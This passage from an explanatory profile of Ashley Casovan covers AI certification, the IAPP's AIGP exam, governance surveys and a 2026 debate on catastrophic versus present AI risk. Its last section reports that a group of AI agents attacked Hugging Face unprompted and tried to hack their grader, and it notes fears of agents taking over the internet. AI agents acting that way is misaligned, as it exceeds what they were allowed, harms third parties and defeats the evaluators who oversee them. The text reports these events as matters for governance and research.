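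- **Unclear objectives.** Draft standards described how to make decisions about AI without settling what those decisions should achieve, such as safety, efficiency or profit.

The group regarded the last problem as the most basic. A certifier can check whether a lender measured the difference in refusal rates between two groups of applicants, but someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The group said governments should decide this, because only they had democratic backing. It also wanted governments to create demand for certification by favouring certified systems when buying AI and requiring certification for high-risk uses.

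In 2020, Casovan argued for moving from principles to practice, and the Institute had started to do so by turning principles from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, into scored questions. The working group went further than Casovan's argument, concluding that such a conversion includes political choices that a nonprofit or a standards committee has no mandate to make.

Several contributors worked for companies that sold audits, testing or AI warranties, and they would benefit if governments made certification compulsory, which is a reason to treat the call for more demand for certification with some care. The call for governments to set the objectives is less self-serving, since it would give certifiers less freedom to choose their own.

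Demand has grown since, though not mainly for independent checks. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK market for AI assurance, a broader term for ways of showing that AI is trustworthy. These companies contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, but third-party specialists were a relatively small part of the market and faced "numerous barriers".

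### From certificates to badges

The half of the pilot that dealt with organisations led to a working certification system. In 2025 the Standards Council accredited MHM Advisory as the first body in Canada to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* reports that evidence from the pilot let the Council do this while the international rules for such certifiers were still in draft. The Council also placed more emphasis on lists of AI systems and on risks from suppliers, both of which had been difficult for ATB.

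Jose Costa of MHM warned buyers about cheap certificates from unaccredited firms, whose competence and impartiality no one has checked. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his point follows from how accreditation works.

MHM's accreditation covers certificates for how an organisation manages AI, not for individual systems, so a scheme like the Institute's is still useful. Sartoretto says that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general and that riskier uses need additional schemes with testable criteria, as in food safety.

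In February 2025, sixteen months after Casovan left the directorship, the Responsible AI Institute announced a move from policy work to practical tools, including badges, benchmarks and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to help companies monitor risk. In *From Policy to Practice* (2025), the Institute cited the retreat from regulation in the United States and Europe and the spread of agents in business.

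The Responsible AI Institute's current programme, TrustX, classifies a system's risk, chooses controls to match, checks the evidence that they work and then issues a badge. The version for finance sorts systems by twelve characteristics, including how much autonomy and authority they have. In November 2026, the institute launched a TrustX Assurance Lab to test whether agents stay within set boundaries (Responsible AI Institute, 2026). These tests could address a weakness of the older scheme because they examine what a system does as well as what its owner has documented.

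TrustX's independence is still in question because it is available to members and the Institute both sets the requirements and issues the badge, much as it did in the ATB pilot. The Responsible AI Institute's *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* tells customers that "your regulator recognizes it", but names no regulator that does and mentions no accreditor. A badge may still be useful to a buyer who has read the evidence behind it, but it offers other buyers less assurance than an accredited certificate would.

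### Advisory and board roles

Casovan has held many advisory posts, most of them also aimed at turning principles into working rules. The OECD lists her in its expert group on AI risk and accountability, and Toronto Metropolitan University's *Our People* lists her on the committee of its responsible AI programme. Other roles appear only in her biographies, including those published by the Vector Institute, MIT Sloan Management Review and the IAPP. Few sources give start or end dates, so the table dates the roles approximately, by her job at the time.

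| Body | Role | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Member of its network of AI experts | From her AI Global years; still listed after October 2023 | Host body |
| Responsible AI Institute | Governing board | From October 2023 | Host body |
| Toronto Metropolitan University | Programme committee | Undated | Host body |
| World Economic Forum | Chair of a certification working group; member of its AI Governance Alliance | Chair while at the Institute; alliance listed after October 2023 | Biographies |
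| CEIMIA, a Montréal centre for AI projects | First international board | Elected before October 2023; still listed afterwards | Her Institute and biographies |
| IFIP, a federation of computing societies | Global Industry Council | While at the Institute and after October 2023 | Biographies |
| US Department of Defense | Adviser on responsible AI | While at the Institute | Biographies |
| US Government Accountability Office | Adviser on responsible AI | During her AI Global years | Biographies |
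| Standards Council of Canada | Co-chair of its AI and Data Standards Collaborative | After October 2023 | Biographies |
| Carleton University | Adjunct professor | After October 2023 | Biographies |

A role that appears only in a biography may well be genuine, and some of these roles have indirect support. The Institute reported a pilot with the Defense Department's Joint AI Center on buying AI, which makes the advisory post plausible, although a project with her employer doesn't show that she was personally appointed. The Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute’s Executive Director- Ashley Casovan Elected to CEIMIA Board* reports her election and names all eight of her fellow directors, who could easily have corrected an error.

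Her World Economic Forum role is less clear. Her biographies call her chair of its certification working group, but the 2024 report, from a group the Forum helped to launch, names Shank as chair. She may have chaired that group earlier or led a separate one. Informa Tech's *AI in Verticals Digital Symposium* connects her position to the Forum's Global AI Action Alliance, which would be consistent with a separate group.

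## The IAPP AI Governance Center and the training of AI governance professionals

Casovan works for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit founded in 2000 that has more than 160 local chapters in 70 countries. The IAPP runs conferences, publishes research, and sells training and exams, and it certifies people rather than AI systems. On 12 October 2023 it announced Casovan as the first managing director of its AI Governance Center.

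The IAPP, a privacy association, took up AI governance partly because its members were already being given the work. Its *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents designing an approach to AI governance were building on privacy programmes. More than 40% were using their existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. For example, a retailer that already asks its teams what customer data a new product collects can also ask whether the product's predictions are equally accurate for different customers. The IAPP also had a commercial reason, since members with new duties are likely customers for new training.

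Casovan's job was to be the association's main public voice on AI governance, direct the centre's content, and deal with industry leaders, policymakers and regulators. The IAPP launched the centre before she arrived and did not list exams among her duties. How much she has shaped the IAPP's AI certification is unknown.

Casovan told the IAPP that what it had done for privacy professionals was "an incredible formula" and that it could also work for AI and for people from other fields. She did not spell out the formula, but its main parts are clear. The IAPP sets out what practitioners should know, teaches it, tests them on it, and requires certificate holders to keep studying. It has separate privacy certifications for law, management and technology, but only one certification for AI, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP).

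### What the AIGP tests

Candidates earn the AIGP by passing a three-hour exam of 100 multiple-choice questions. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) divides the body of knowledge, the outline of what candidates should know, into four parts:

- Foundations: what AI is, why it needs governance, and what policies an organisation should have
- Laws and standards: how privacy law and other existing laws apply to AI, plus AI-specific laws and industry standards
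- Development: how to govern a system's design, training data, testing, release and maintenance
- Deployment: how to decide whether to use a system, assess it and oversee its use

In one sample question, candidates must choose which three of five things a company should track once a model is in use. The correct answers are data quality, data drift (changes over time in the data the model receives), and speed and computing use. The two wrong answers concern how the developer trained the model. A candidate who picks only two of the three correct answers gets no credit.

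Only 85 of the 100 questions on the AIGP exam count toward the score, according to *How to Study for the AIGP*, a guide from Training Camp, which sells exam preparation. The other 15 are being tested for use in later exams. About 30% of the questions belong to case studies, in which candidates read a short set of facts and answer several questions about it. Scores range from 100 to 500, and 300 is a pass. Scores are scaled, so a 300 does not mean that a candidate answered 60% of the questions correctly.

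The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study for the AIGP credential. Holders then need 20 credits of continuing education a year and must pay either a $250 maintenance fee every two years or $295 a year for membership, which includes the fee. The study guide does not give the number of AIGP holders, so it is hard to judge how widely the credential has spread.

In February 2025 the IAPP condensed the exam's seven subject areas into four. It dropped the history of AI, laws not yet adopted, and content it considered "too technical and not tied to governance", according to the IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. It added the differences between AI developers, deployers and users, the types of AI model, and performing or reviewing an impact assessment. Training Camp reports that a further revision in February 2026 gave more weight to suppliers and to managing systems throughout their working lives.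 These changes should make the exam more useful to organisations that buy their AI, as most Canadian departments do.

### What a personal certificate can show

The IAPP says in its study guide that the AIGP demonstrates "the ability to deploy AI in a manner that abates risk". A multiple-choice exam can't fully support that claim, because nobody observes the candidate deploying AI. It can show that the candidate understood the main terms, laws and procedures on the day, and could apply them to a short written case.

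The exam also doesn't assess the systems that a holder goes on to oversee. A bank's head of AI governance who has the AIGP will probably know to ask how often the lending software refuses women compared with men. But a customer can't tell from the certificate whether she got the figures, whether they were acceptable, or whether the bank would have let her stop the launch. The Institute's scheme relied heavily on companies' own documents, but its questions were at least about the lending system itself.

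Training people still has advantages over certifying systems. A company may have hundreds of AI tools, most of them too minor to justify an outside audit, and suppliers can change them at any time. An employee who understands the risks can notice a change long before an auditor returns. Auditors need training too, so certification also depends on it.

The best evidence for the AIGP would be a comparison of similar organisations with and without certified staff, to see which caught more problems before release. In the IAPP's own research, Heather Domin, who heads responsible AI at the technology company HCLTech and holds the AIGP herself, says that the certification makes job candidates stand out. That is weaker evidence, because it concerns hiring rather than the safety of AI systems.

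### Who does the work

That research is the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues. Casovan was one of its four contributors. The IAPP produced it with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. It came out in mid-April 2025, according to Treasury & Risk (2025), but its survey dates from spring 2024. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories responded, and seven companies provided case studies.

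In the survey, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, including close to 90% of those already using AI and 30% of those not yet using it. The department leading the work varied by organisation. It was privacy in 22%, legal and compliance in another 22%, IT in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%.

The lead department often relies on several others. At Mastercard, a core team that includes lawyers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI projects. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. IBM gave the work to its Chief Privacy Office, which it eventually renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology.

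Only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no additional staff in the next year, yet just 8% said that their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional. Most of the others presumably expected to give the work to existing employees. A later IAPP salary survey is consistent with this. According to *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a summary by the compliance company Captain Compliance, 36% of respondents had AI duties, and 98% of those also worked on privacy.

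Sentinella and colleagues suggest that privacy or ethics and compliance departments are probably the best choice to lead AI governance. They base this on respondents' confidence in complying with the European Union's AI Act, which places extra requirements on high-risk uses such as recruitment. Overall, 52% of respondents were at least somewhat confident. The figure was 67% where privacy led and 74% where ethics and compliance did, but only 36% where IT did. However, being confident doesn't mean an organization complies, and an IT department may be less confident because it knows more about what could go wrong.

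### How short is the money?

AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, an undated interview with Casovan, cites IAPP research in which 48% of companies said they lacked the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals. AdExchanger does not name the survey, but it may be the one described in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025). That survey of IAPP members had 74 questions, ran between April and June 2025, and received more than 600 responses from 45 countries and territories.

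The figure needs some caution, because the same article says that privacy teams have primary responsibility for AI governance in 67% of companies, about three times the 22% that the IAPP published. The 67% may instead be the share who were confident about the AI Act where privacy teams led AI governance.

In the governance survey reported in the IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 respondents each chose the three most important of 22 risks to digital governance. The most common choice, at 24%, was that politicians were giving governance and compliance a lower priority.

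| Source | Respondents | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| IAPP survey, spring 2024 | More than 670 | AI governance budget is less than sufficient | 64% |
| IAPP research cited by AdExchanger | Not given | Company lacks budget and resources for governance professionals | 48% |
| IAPP survey, 2026 | Nearly 600 | Lack of budget and resources is a top-three risk | 20% |

The percentages could have fallen without the problem shrinking, since someone can have too little money and still consider three other risks more important.

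The IAPP sells membership, training and certification in the field it surveys, so it benefits when companies believe they need more trained staff. Credo AI has a similar interest. Casovan told AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". The bias could be larger, because a company with no privacy staff is unlikely to answer an IAPP survey and is probably also less likely to have anyone working on AI governance. The 77% figure may therefore be too high.

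Some of the findings are less favourable to the IAPP. Only 13% of respondents named a lack of professional training or certification as an obstacle, while 49% named a poor understanding of AI and the same share named a poor understanding of their organisation's obligations. Training could help with both, but much of it would have to reach managers and engineers who will never take the AIGP.

### Against treating AI as one thing

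When Casovan joined the IAPP, she said that people too often discuss AI as a single technology. She said that different systems "all function differently" and that grouping them together makes it hard to understand what AI is or decide how to oversee it. For example, a chatbot that invents a court case has little in common, as an engineering problem, with a scanner that misses a tumour.

She makes a similar point about purpose. She gave AdExchanger an example from her time in the Canadian government, where there was interest in telling Indigenous people about benefits they were entitled to. The aim was good, but given the history, the idea raised sensitive questions about what data to collect and how to divide people into groups. An advertiser could use similar methods for a worse purpose.

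If the risks depend on both the technology and its use, one profession is unlikely to see them all. In answers for an MIT Sloan Management Review expert panel while she was still at the Institute, Casovan described two ways companies get this wrong. Some executives think statistical tests or better data will solve everything. Others lead responsible AI programmes without any oversight of the technology their company uses, and write requirements so general that they raise more questions for engineers than they answer. She preferred a governance board with members from business, technology, policy and law.

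The panel also asked whether most responsible AI programmes were unprepared for the risks of generative tools. Casovan strongly agreed, mainly because she didn't believe most organisations had strong programmes for any kind of AI. She thought the basic method still applied: work out the possible harm, choose safeguards and keep monitoring. She took a similar view of Canada's Directive.

She gave no figures, but the IAPP's survey the following spring offers some support. More than half of respondents said their organisation had not fully established AI risk management.

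She was also doubtful about how companies handled AI from outside suppliers. She advised them to decide in advance how to evaluate a vendor, what the contract must include and who will monitor the product. By the time of the AdExchanger interview, she was telling companies to first find out where they had AI, because an ordinary software update can add a chatbot that nobody asked for.

### "Finding the middle road"

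In her column of 2 December 2026, Casovan describes a year in which the mood changed. In January, she writes, the emphasis was on adopting AI faster, especially in the United States. By December, organisations had gone from "tokenmaxxing" to "tokenminimization", or from using as much AI as possible to using it more sparingly. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes.)

She also thinks that people in the United States, particularly on the coasts, mostly discuss catastrophic risk, such as losing control of AI systems, while people elsewhere tend to focus more on harm from systems already in use, which laws such as the AI Act address.

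Two leading AI companies had just published essays. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it.

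Casovan replies that these decisions are not only for developers at the leading laboratories. The people who buy, use and govern AI also shape what it does in workplaces and in society. A hospital, for instance, decides whether a tool for sorting emergency patients advises nurses or replaces them, whatever the developer intended.

Her evidence comes mostly from the IAPP's recent congress in Brussels. A year earlier, speakers had given general presentations on the AI Act. This time, with the deadline for high-risk systems approaching, they discussed how to apply technical standards, including EN 18286, a European standard for quality management. She found the change striking, but people who attend a governance conference are probably better prepared than most.

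Casovan also spoke there on a panel about AI assurance with Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Anahita Valakche of Microsoft. The panel distinguished catastrophic risk from high risk and considered both worth reducing. But Casovan reports a concern raised in the discussion that fear of catastrophe "can overshadow current issues with AI adoption", though she does not fully endorse it.

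Casovan looks for what the two camps share. Both want people to direct the growth of AI, stay involved throughout a system's life, and carry out independent audits and evaluations. She hopes that in 2027 the idea "moves beyond rhetoric".

### The case for putting catastrophe first

The column also mentions an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two main reasons for slowing down the most advanced AI. One is that AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, so its abilities could grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand and control it.

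The other is an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

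He thinks a delay would be useful now in a way it was not in 2023, because current models are advanced enough for researchers to see what goes wrong. An extra year or two of that research could greatly reduce the danger. The argument for priority is strong if he is right about the timing. A regulator can order a lender to correct an unfair system and compensate its customers, but there may be no comparable remedy after people lose control of a powerful one.

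Casovan's point about buyers and users does not really answer this. A bank that refuses to buy a model can't stop the developer from training it, and the harm to Hugging Face did not come from a product it had chosen badly. Laboratories and governments bear most of the responsibility for this kind of risk.

On the other hand, Amodei's 6 to 12 months is a worry about the future, while people are already losing jobs or benefits to faulty systems. Even if the laboratories slowed down, a benefits office would still need to know how to use the models it already has. The two kinds of work also compete less than the panel's concern might suggest, because a hospital's governance staff would not otherwise be inspecting a laboratory's training methods. They compete mainly for the attention of lawmakers and the public, and there the concern is reasonable.

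The agreement Casovan identifies is most concrete on independent checks. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, and Anthropic has started to do this. His outline for legislation also includes testing and auditing. Human involvement is a shared but less specific aim. It can mean that an official reviews each refusal in a benefits office, but in an AI laboratory it means that someone can hold back a model that even its developers don't fully understand, which is a much harder job to train people for.
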